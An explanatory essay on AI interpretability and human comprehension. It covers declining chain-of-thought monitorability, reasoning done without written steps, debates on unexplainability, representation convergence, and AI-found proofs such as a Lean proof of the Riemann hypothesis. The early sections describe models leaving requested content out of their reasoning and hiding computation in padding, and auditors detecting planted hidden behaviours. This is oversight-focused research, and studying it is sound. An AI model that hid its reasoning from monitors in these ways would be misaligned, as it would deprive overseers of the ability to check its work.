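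Training by reward has mixed effects. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that rewarding models for correct answers to checkable problems can make their written reasoning more informative, even when nobody intends it. Chen and colleagues also saw the faithfulness of this reasoning improve at first with this kind of training, but it levelled off well short of full disclosure.

### How much reasoning goes unwritten

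A chain of thought can also mislead by leaving reasoning out, and newer models can do far more without writing out their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that several properties that let people follow what AI systems are doing are weakening. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of this is happening faster than the researchers had expected.

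In one test, the researchers gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. They rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no earlier model they tested had got beyond problems rated at about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

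Mathematics problems alone may overstate the model's ability, so it helps that another group tested it on a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses 37 sets of problems, including logic puzzles, science questions and programming, and calculates a 50% time horizon like METR's, but for work done without a chain of thought. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Astra's is hard to estimate because it scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, and there are too few long tasks to show where it begins to fail.

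| How the horizon is calculated (short-answer tasks) | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|
| All the real tasks | 150 minutes |
| Real tasks plus ten imaginary sets of long tasks that Astra always fails | 19 minutes |
| Only tasks that Astra sometimes fails | 9 minutes |

The researchers' best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. A commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail all the imaginary tasks, and said only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. Even that would be earlier than the researchers had forecast, since they had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

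Astra's unwritten reasoning is also uneven. Without writing anything, it solved only 31% of the sudokus but 92% of the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles, compared with 28% of those puzzles for GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on questions that require several facts in sequence, though Astra still failed some.

The first group also added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each competition mathematics problem, and Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points from 77%. The numbers contained no information about the problem, but they gave the network more places to compute before it had to answer. Text that looks like padding can therefore accompany useful reasoning that nobody can read, which makes it harder to judge reasoning by its length.

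OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that as a model gets better at predicting text in the first stage of training, it also gets better at reasoning without writing the steps down. They measured prediction by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average error, so a lower number is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. The finding makes sense because training text often gives the answer to a question straight away, and a network can predict that answer only by doing the reasoning internally. Some changes to the network's design had a similar effect.

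Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. When AISI told models to leave certain content out of it, recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones, but they struggled to keep the content out over tens of thousands of words. Wang and colleagues found that training by reward and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. AISI's tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out without being asked.

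### Whether better tools will keep up

Some aspects of more capable models can still be understood. Lindsey and colleagues compared the features that were active when a model read the same paragraph in English, French and Chinese. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of them across languages than a smaller model did. If one set of features handles opposites such as "small" and "large" in all three languages, a researcher has to explain it only once. Researchers could also interpret Cammarata's image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. The larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds of car, while the smaller ones used a single neuron for many kinds.

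Studying neurons is also getting easier because AI agents can now write and test the descriptions, though people must decide how far to trust the agents. The obstacle is probably the number of parts that act together. Thousands of agents can easily share the work of labelling neurons, and a label stays useful once somebody has checked it. But explaining one decision requires leaving out nearly everything that happened inside the network while keeping what mattered, and nobody has shown how to do this reliably for a frontier model.

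AI models are currently becoming able to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to understand. But the longest tasks that leading agents can finish take people many hours, and even 40 minutes of unwritten work is a small part of that, so models probably still have to write down much of their reasoning on long jobs. How long this lasts depends on whether unwritten reasoning keeps growing faster than the length of the jobs, and on whether companies choose designs that keep more of the work in text. If unwritten reasoning grows because models get better at predicting text, though, a company could avoid it entirely only by accepting a less capable model.

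Optimists could best test their view by studying the neurons of a new model and correctly predicting some unusual behaviour before anybody has seen it. So far, auditors using this method have mostly found hidden behaviours that other researchers had planted. Success would also require that people be capable of understanding the network's methods. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" and describe it as a conjecture.

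## Whether some machine reasoning could be beyond any human's understanding

Researchers with better tools might one day be able to read an opaque network, but no human could understand an incomprehensible one, even with a full and accurate explanation. An explanation might be beyond every human's understanding for three reasons.

- It might be too long. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 60 years would get through about 2.6 billion words. A trillion-word explanation would take nearly 400 such lifetimes, even if every sentence was easy.
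- It might be too intricate. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, so they would struggle with a conclusion that depended on how 20 facts all affected one another, even if the facts fitted on one page.
- It might use concepts that no human can form. Philosophers call this condition cognitive closure.

An immortal reader with endless paper could finish the trillion words. The same reader could also work through the 190 pairs of the 20 facts one at a time, writing down the results. But time and paper might not supply a missing concept, just as Vinge's sped-up dog would never understand calculus, however long its owner spent explaining it.

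In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) thinks a scientist could more easily explain quantum physics to a severely disabled four-year-old with no language than a superintelligence could explain some of its decisions to the smartest human. An ordinary four-year-old would be a weaker example, because some grow up to be physicists. The comparison shows how large he believes the gap would be, but it is not evidence that the gap is that large.

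### A loan decision with a hundred factors

Yampolskiy makes two claims about superintelligent AI that acts in new and unrestricted situations. The first, unexplainability, is that for certain decisions no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that for certain decisions no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. For human readers, the two claims are nearly the same. Unexplainability is a little broader because he also applies it to AI readers. For example, copying one network's parameters into another would not give the second network an explanation of the first one's decisions.

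His main example is an AI that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve a loan. A list of all the facts and the network's parameters would be accurate but useless. An explanation that mentioned only the one or two most important facts would be easy to follow, but it would be inaccurate because the others also affected the decision.

In a simplified version, each fact adds or subtracts points, and the bank lends to anyone whose total is above zero. Two applicants each lose 30 points for missed payments and 12 for a short work history.

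| Applicant | Two largest factors | Other 98 factors | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −42 | +35 | −7 | Refuse |
| B | −42 | +45 | +3 | Approve |

If the bank tells A that the two largest factors caused the refusal, A could reasonably but wrongly expect it to refuse B as well. The bank could instead tell A, "Without the missed payments, we would have approved your loan." This one-sentence explanation is completely true, since A's total would have been +23. In a real neural network the factors interact, so none has a fixed number of points, but the bank could still remove the missed payments from the application and run the network again.

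So an explanation can be entirely accurate without being complete, and Yampolskiy's argument works only if accuracy requires completeness. Whether people need a complete explanation depends on what they want it for. A is probably satisfied with one sentence, but a regulator who wants a guarantee that the network never discriminates needs far more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying that people can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision".

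No human explanation would meet the standard of completeness either. A judge who gives reasons for a sentence leaves out almost everything that happened in their brain. Yampolskiy accepts this, pointing out that people can't say how they recognise faces, and that in experiments, patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated often made up reasons for what they had just done. He takes this as a sign that unexplainability affects all sufficiently complex minds, and writes that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. The same evidence could just as well be a sign that the standard is too strict, since people learn a great deal from one another's incomplete explanations.

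### The compression argument

Yampolskiy also tries to prove his claim mathematically. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model but keep everything relevant to the decision. He compares this to lossless compression, which shortens a file so that a computer can recover the original exactly. Since no method can shorten every file, he concludes that some decisions have no useful explanation.

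No method can shorten every file. For example, there are eight strings of three bits (000, 001 and so on) but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one. If every three-bit string had a shorter code, two of them would have to share a code, and nobody could tell which string it stood for.

Long strings are hardly ever compressible by much. To save at least 10 bits on a string of *n* bits, the code can have at most *n* − 10 bits. The number of codes that short is

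2^(n−10) + 2^(n−11) + … + 1 = 2^(n−9) − 1.

There are 2^n strings, so fewer than 1 in 512 of them can be shortened by 10 bits or more.

Like the no-free-lunch theorems, this count gives every possibility equal weight, but a trained system's decisions are far more orderly than most strings. Suppose the bank's scoring system has made a million decisions, which take a million bits to record. If each of the hundred factors has a 32-bit number of points, the scoring rule takes only 3,200 bits, and anyone who has the rule and the applications can reproduce the whole record. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that a network can handle new cases only if it has learned regularities from its training data, and that regularities make compression possible. A network trained on random data can memorise the answers but never learns to generalise.

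Yampolskiy argues that an AI limited to decisions it can explain would not make the best decisions. But he assumes what he needed to prove, that the best decisions often can't be compressed into an explanation.

His conclusion might still be right, because the explanation could be too long to understand even if the network's decisions weren't random. If researchers compressed a network of 100 billion parameters a thousandfold, they would still have 100 million numbers to understand.

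### Weaker and stronger machines

Yampolskiy's next argument relies on the fact that simple kinds of machine can't recognise some patterns that more powerful kinds can. Imagine a machine with seven internal states that reads a row of brackets and checks whether they balance. It could have read any number of opening brackets from 0 to 7. That makes eight possible counts but only seven states, so at least two counts must leave the machine in the same state. Suppose they are 3 and 5. The machine will then give the same result for three opening brackets followed by three closing ones, which balance, as for five followed by three, which don't.

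He thinks people would be in a similar position with a superintelligence. But the seven-state machine would succeed if it could keep notes, as people can. Yampolskiy concedes that, given infinite time, people and superintelligences belong in theory to the same class of machine. A real superintelligence would also have a finite memory, so the difference would be in size and speed. The argument therefore supports the possibility that some explanations would be too long or intricate for people, but it doesn't show that any would need concepts people can't form.

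He also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it could never fully understand a mind with many more. But understanding a system doesn't require a separate mental state for each of its states. Anyone can understand a counter that just adds one each time, even if it has a quadrillion binary digits. Such a counter has more possible states than a 60-terabyte memory, which is a high estimate of the brain's memory capacity.

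Yampolskiy suggests that nobody could understand a concept that required an IQ above 250, since no one has ever scored that high. But IQ compares people with one another. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above average, which would be rarer than one person in 10^22, so the number doesn't identify any particular level of difficulty. He also says that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing it. That gives some reason for optimism, because people may be able to understand ideas they could never have come up with, as students do when they learn calculus.

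### What Charlesworth proved

Yampolskiy also cites two results from logic. He treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as proofs, and applies Gödel's theorem that some true statements have no proof. But every decision a machine has made has at least one complete account, the record of the calculation. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, adds that Gödel's theorem would apply to human reasoning only if people never made mistakes and reasoned entirely by formal rules. People do make mistakes, and in experiments that asked them to estimate magnitudes, about a third were wrong by roughly 30,000%.

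*The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) explains the other result, Charlesworth's own theorem about programs that try to solve the halting problem. Let A be any agent, such as a person, a group or an AI, and let S be a program that answers questions about whether other programs stop, though its answers may be wrong. If A can prove certain facts about which answers S gives and whether they are correct, then A can also prove that S fails on a halting problem that A can solve.

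As in Turing's proof, there is a program, S′, that does the opposite of whatever S predicts about it. If S never answers, S′ runs forever. So S can never be right about S′. An agent that can prove how S responds to S′ can work out what S′ does, and so solve a problem that S can't.

Suppose S is a perfect simulation of A. S would have to solve every halting problem that A can, so A can't prove all those facts about S. Charlesworth combines this with the computer scientist Donald Knuth's idea that people don't really understand something until they can teach it to a computer. If fully understanding a thing requires being able to prove such facts about a program that simulates it, no agent can fully understand itself. Charlesworth does not say whether Knuth's idea is true.

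The theorem applies to agents that make mistakes, which is an advantage over arguments from Gödel. But Charlesworth describes it as a limit only on what an agent can prove about itself, so it doesn't prove that people can't understand AI. Read in reverse, it does imply that people couldn't prove all the required facts about a program that solved every halting problem that people can solve. But the only gap it guarantees in what people could prove is about S′, which is designed to defeat that particular program. People could fail to close this gap and still understand how the program does other things, such as translating Portuguese.

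Yampolskiy goes too far in inferring that a system couldn't explain itself if it doesn't comprehend itself. A doctor can explain a diagnosis without being able to prove anything about how their own brain would handle every possible question.

### Cognitive closure or universal explainers

The case for concepts that no human could form comes mainly from philosophy, and none of these proofs shows that such concepts exist. Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that the human mind may be unable to form a concept of whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, though he thought the property was a natural one. Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which people might solve, from mysteries, which human minds cannot. He notes that a rat can learn a complicated maze but not one that requires it to turn at every prime number. Human minds are also products of biology, so he expects them to have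 limits too.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He relies partly on the theory of computation, which holds that any ordinary computer can carry out the calculations of any other if it has enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same. Deutsch concludes that a superhuman mind could only be faster or have more memory, and people can use technology to gain more of both. He regards the claim that humans could never grasp some explicable things as little better than an appeal to the supernatural.

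If Deutsch is right, Chomsky's comparison with animals is much weaker. Unlike rats, people can follow arbitrary written instructions, so they may have crossed a threshold that rats haven't.

But universality in this sense leaves out how much time and memory a computation needs. A high-end AI chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. A person who did one operation a second would need about 32 million years to repeat one second of the chip's work. Using another computer would speed this up, but then it's unclear whether the person or the computer understands the reasoning. Similarly, Charlesworth says that if a person needs a computer to meet his theorem's conditions, the theorem's conclusion applies to the person and computer together, not to the person alone.

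A more basic objection is that carrying out a calculation isn't the same as understanding it. John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese perfectly by following written rules, without knowing a word of the language. Deutsch thinks people create new explanations by guessing and criticising their guesses, which he considers much more than following rules. But the mathematical result about universal computers covers only rule-following.

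History gives Deutsch's view some support. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but mathematicians can work out that it has 16 corners. Physicists use quantum theory to make extremely precise predictions, even though it clashes with everyday ideas about objects. In both cases, people used mathematics to get around a limit on what they could imagine. McGinn's supporters could reply that physicists have learned to use quantum theory without really understanding it.

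Nobody can settle the dispute by giving an example of a concept humans can't form, because anyone who could describe it properly would already have formed it. The lack of examples is therefore not evidence against cognitive closure, but it means the case for closure rests on comparisons with animals. The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems, because an explanation that takes 32 million years to follow is as useless to a person as one that relies on a concept humans can't form.

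### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask whether a neural network could rely on concepts that nobody can translate into terms people understand, which they call alien concepts. Suppose a network uses 1,000 concepts and people already have 800 of them. With good teaching, people might learn 190 of the other 200, and the remaining ten could be alien concepts.

The strong form of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand everything important to an AI system's behaviour. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people plenty of time, concise explanations and memory aids, so the principle could be true even if no unaided person could follow some of the explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true, and they ask other researchers to prove or refute them.

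The strong form applies only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. Until someone does, a defender could answer any counterexample by saying the machine belongs to a different class. The weak form is easier to test but less reassuring, because even if people understood 99% of what a machine did, the other 1% could include its most dangerous decisions.

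The most direct test is to try to teach people a machine's concepts, as researchers have done with chess grandmasters. A less direct test is to compare how machines and brains represent the world. If they represent it in similar ways, people are more likely to be able to learn a machine's concepts.

### Whether machines and brains represent the world alike

A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its representation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different designs and training data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

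Two networks' lists of numbers can't be compared directly, so Huh and colleagues compared which pictures each network treats as similar. If four of the ten closest matches for a photo of a lighthouse are the same in both networks, the pair scores 0.4 on that photo. Their overall score is the average over all the photos. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks were also more similar to one another.

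They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, which is far from full agreement but well above the 0.01 or so expected if each model had picked its ten matches at random from 1,000 items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also report that language models trained to predict text arrange colours much as people perceive them.

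Huh and colleagues argue that more general systems should become more alike, because fewer ways of representing the world work for many tasks than for a few. A superintelligence would be very general, so this reasoning favours convergence. But they also think that special-purpose systems may use shortcuts unrelated to reality, and that some of the convergence may come from researchers trying to build AI that thinks like people.

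Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures exaggerate the similarity between larger networks. Larger networks represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and longer lists look more alike by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 48 layers have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to have a close match by chance.

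To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled how items in one network were paired with items in the other, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which things were close neighbours, but not in how close they were. Two networks might both place otters next to beavers, for example, but at different distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures behind these two results differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, but doesn't show that they are converging on reality.

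Even if machines are becoming more alike, they may not be becoming more like people. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), if brains share the same ideal representation, larger and more broadly trained models should match brain activity better. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) found some support for this prediction in DINOv3, a family of vision models. Larger versions better predicted activity in higher-level regions of the human brain. Versions trained on the kinds of scenes people see also did better than versions trained on satellite images or pictures of cells.

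Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the opposite trend when they compared vision models with recordings of monkeys' brain activity. As models got better at naming the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they also got better at predicting the activity of neurons in a part of the brain that recognises objects, but only up to about 70% accuracy. Models at that level explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate models explained less. EVA-02, a 2023 model that outperformed people at recognising the objects, predicted the neurons' activity no better than a small model from 2019.

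The two studies don't necessarily conflict. One varied the size and training data of a single family of models and used human brains, while the other compared hundreds of different models and used monkeys. But Linsley and colleagues also compared models with people. They had volunteers mark the parts of each picture that helped them recognise the object, then worked out which parts the models relied on. Once models passed a certain accuracy, further gains in accuracy came with less agreement between the parts they relied on and the parts the volunteers had marked.

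The difference was avoidable, because Linsley and colleagues trained models to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, and these models also matched the monkeys' neurons better. Linsley and colleagues describe the strategies of the most accurate models as often inscrutable, but several of their examples are easy to understand. The models were using watermarks, labels and background textures, which people can see but don't usually use to recognise an object. A machine can work very differently from a person without using any concept that people lack. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 differently from the way children learn to at school, but its method can be explained in a few sentences.

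## What people have learned from systems that outperform them

Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding gives no better answers than the method taught in school. Machine methods that work better than anything people have found are a harder test of human understanding. Chess and Go programs have used such methods for years, and in 2026 AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

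### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so it may have found ideas that human players lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for such ideas and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters (*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023).

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's representations of chess positions. For a given position, they took representations from the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred and from one it rated clearly worse. They then looked for a list of weights, v, such that

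v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

for every pair. Here z⁺ comes from the better continuation, z⁻ comes from the worse one, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Many lists of weights can satisfy this, so the researchers chose one made up mostly of zeros, which keeps the concept simple.

Suppose representations had only three numbers. In one position, the better line gives (2, 5, 1) and the worse line gives (2, 1, 1). In another, the better line gives (4, 3, 0) and the worse line gives (6, 2, 0). Only the second number is higher for the better line in both positions, so v = (0, 1, 0) scores the better line higher each time. Nobody yet knows what the second number means in chess terms. To find out, you would look at positions where it is especially high.

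This procedure produces many candidate concepts, some of them useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet play the right moves in positions that showed the concept strongly, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. The concept passed if this version improved more than it did after training on unrelated positions.

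The second filter tested whether the concept was new to people. The researchers extracted common patterns from representations of two sets of games, AlphaZero's and those between strong human players. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns could reproduce it more accurately than the human ones.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, then studied puzzles alongside the continuations AlphaZero chose, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them an explanation in words. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first ones.

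This evidence is encouraging but limited. Each concept had only a few puzzles, and no comparison group solved the same puzzles without the lesson, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from easier puzzles. Answers were counted as correct if they matched the move AlphaZero would have chosen, so a grandmaster might have learned to pick such moves without being able to say what they had in common.

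Schut and colleagues showed people only concepts that a weaker network had already learned, so we can learn little from the results about the concepts that failed this first filter. Some may have been meaningless, while others may have been real ideas that take more than a few examples to teach.

### Move 37 and Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016, AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, next to one of Lee's stones. Traditional advice was against this because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the side. AlphaGo's network, trained partly on human games, gave a probability of about one in 10,000 that a person would play there. Some professional commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

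Move 37 showed that a machine could reject a common human judgement about good play and win, but not that people couldn't understand the reason. The move gave up territory at the side for influence over the centre, a trade Go players make all the time. They had misjudged how much the influence was worth. The move alone also doesn't show how much it contributed to winning a game of about 200 moves.

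People make surprising moves too. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played, and AlphaGo went on to lose that game. AlphaGo won the match four games to one.

Changes in human play afterwards are better evidence than any single move. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program stronger than any person to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have made. A move that cuts the chance of winning from 52% to 50% is better than one that cuts it to 45%.

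The quality of professionals' moves improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Shin and colleagues also found that novel moves, meaning ones that nobody in their records had played before in the same situation, became more common and more closely associated with good play.

Some of this must be imitation, since professionals study with strong programs, and anyone who memorises a program's opening moves will score well when a similar program rates their play. Other changes in how professionals trained could also have contributed. But memorising is of limited use once an opponent leaves the familiar sequence, and Go games usually become unique quite early. The increase in novelty suggests that the programs also made players more willing to try moves their teachers would have discouraged.

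### A proof in 17 million lines

The mathematician Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematics has now had its own move 37. The comparison is useful partly because of how the two differ, since a good Go player can explain move 37 in a few sentences, and nobody could do that for the proof when it came out.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number t, about one number in every ln t (the natural logarithm of t) is prime. Adding up the fractions 1/ln t gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below a million, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimate of primes below x is less than (√x × ln x) / (8π) for every x above 2,657. This limit is about 550 when x is a million. Mathematicians could check this for particular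 values of x, but they couldn't prove it for all of them.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The only paper he published was a short note. The proof was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), it filled 175,187 files and had no comments to help a reader. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks it was probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written.

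The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. They had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had done this on their own machines.
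3. The code proves that exact statement, and not one that somebody had quietly redefined.
4. Every step follows from the rules of logic, according to several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages.

The fourth check relies on a small program called a kernel, which rejects any step that breaks a fixed set of logical rules. The check doesn't depend on what the proof is about or who wrote it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independently written kernel accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days just to read it through.

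Mathematicians were certain of the theorem within a day, but Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), an essay on what the proof means for mathematicians, quotes the remark.

A much simpler theorem shows the difference between knowing that something is true and knowing why. Adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, always gives a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. You can prove this with a few lines of algebra and check each line without seeing why the result holds. You can also prove it by drawing a square of dots, and this proof shows why, because adding an L-shaped border always takes the next odd number of dots and makes the next square.

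People did know something about how the Riemann proof worked. Maier reports that it developed from a method Sergei Stepanov had used to settle a similar question about curves. To show that a set contains few points, you find a polynomial (an expression such as x³ − 2x) that has a repeated zero at every point in the set. A polynomial of degree 30 has at most 30 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a triple zero at every point, the set has at most 10 points.

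Repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of using a long chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another, to imitate them. A specialist can learn something from that description, but Maier wrote two days after the release that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end.

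### How much of the length was necessary

Much of the difficulty in understanding the proof came from careless writing. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a version in ordinary language ran to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had decided that he couldn't produce anything readable, so he let the proof grow, and he guessed that most of it would turn out to be unnecessary.

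He was soon proved right. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new Lean proof of the same theorems. It had about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The compact edition has less than 0.5% as many lines as the original and passed the same kinds of checks. The reader who needed 590 days for the original could read the compact edition in three.

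The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one, so cutting lines does not always make a proof easier to follow. Fermat's Last Theorem also shows that length is a poor measure of difficulty. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude translated the theorem's proof into Lean. The Lean version is nearly as long as the original Riemann proof, yet number theorists have understood the argument for Fermat's theorem for decades. Lean requires every detail, including facts that a paper would take from earlier work.

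First proofs by people can be bloated too. In 1799, Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. The proof had a gap, and most mathematicians ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824.

Removing the padding still leaves some of the difficulty. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has been writing a guide in the style of ordinary mathematics with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The 265-page version of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it fully proves. The Lean code has no such gaps, so a computer has checked these parts of the argument, but people still lack an explanation of them that they can read.

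By the end of November, more people were working to explain the proof. McBurnett lists a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, also by Rubinstein, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University that lists the steps Adriazola took on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map that links the argument to the code. The company Axiom extended the method to a broader version of the hypothesis, but its result still depends on three published theorems that it has not formalised. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

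It is too early to say how far this will get, but none of it suggests that people have met a concept they cannot form. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's enormous searches. Zador isn't a mathematician and generated the analysis automatically, so this judgement is tentative. If it is right, the main obstacles to understanding the proof are the number of steps and the range of fields they come from. Few people know all those fields, and Alpöge was not an expert in some of them.

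According to McBurnett, Alpöge draws a somewhat different lesson: mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and real difficulty is a sign of a bad setup. Both views could be correct. A proof built from existing concepts can be very hard to follow until somebody invents a better one, just as long multiplication is much harder with Roman numerals than with modern digits.

### Proofs that are readable and wrong

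On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, announced his own 940-page proof, which was entirely human work. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument relied on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so Masullo had in effect assumed what he set out to prove.

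Readability is a poor guide to truth, at least in mathematics, since Masullo's readable argument failed and Alpöge's was correct even though nobody could read it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, point out that published human proofs often have gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. They conclude that a proof has never been a flawless chain of logic. In their view, a proof must be something people can share and gain insight from, so Alpöge's code does not count as one.

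This is partly a dispute about a word. On either definition, the checkers have established that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Yates notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results on the assumption that it was. All of those results now hold without that assumption, and people can use them without understanding Alpöge's argument. But people can't yet adapt the argument to other problems by hand, or say which parts of it matter.

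### Results that people absorbed faster

Other AI discoveries in 2026 were much easier to understand. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and rearranging the same four points into two equilateral triangles with unit sides that share a side gives five. Erdős conjectured a limit on how fast the number can grow as n increases. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with constructions from a distant field, algebraic number theory.

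On the same day, nine mathematicians published a companion paper in which they checked the argument and put it into human terms. Park (2026) stresses in *Automation Without Understanding* that these experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before other mathematicians could absorb it. Computer checking came later and went less smoothly. One attempt to translate the disproof into Lean filled gaps with placeholders instead of proofs, and another had to assume two deep theorems that nobody had yet formalised. People understood this result before a computer had fully checked it, whereas the reverse happened with the Riemann hypothesis.

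The second example is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices, and decades of work had cut the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4. For n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, that means about 5.6 million operations instead of the school method's billion. Outside researchers have since independently proved that the method works, according to Andreas Maier's "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2" (November 2026).

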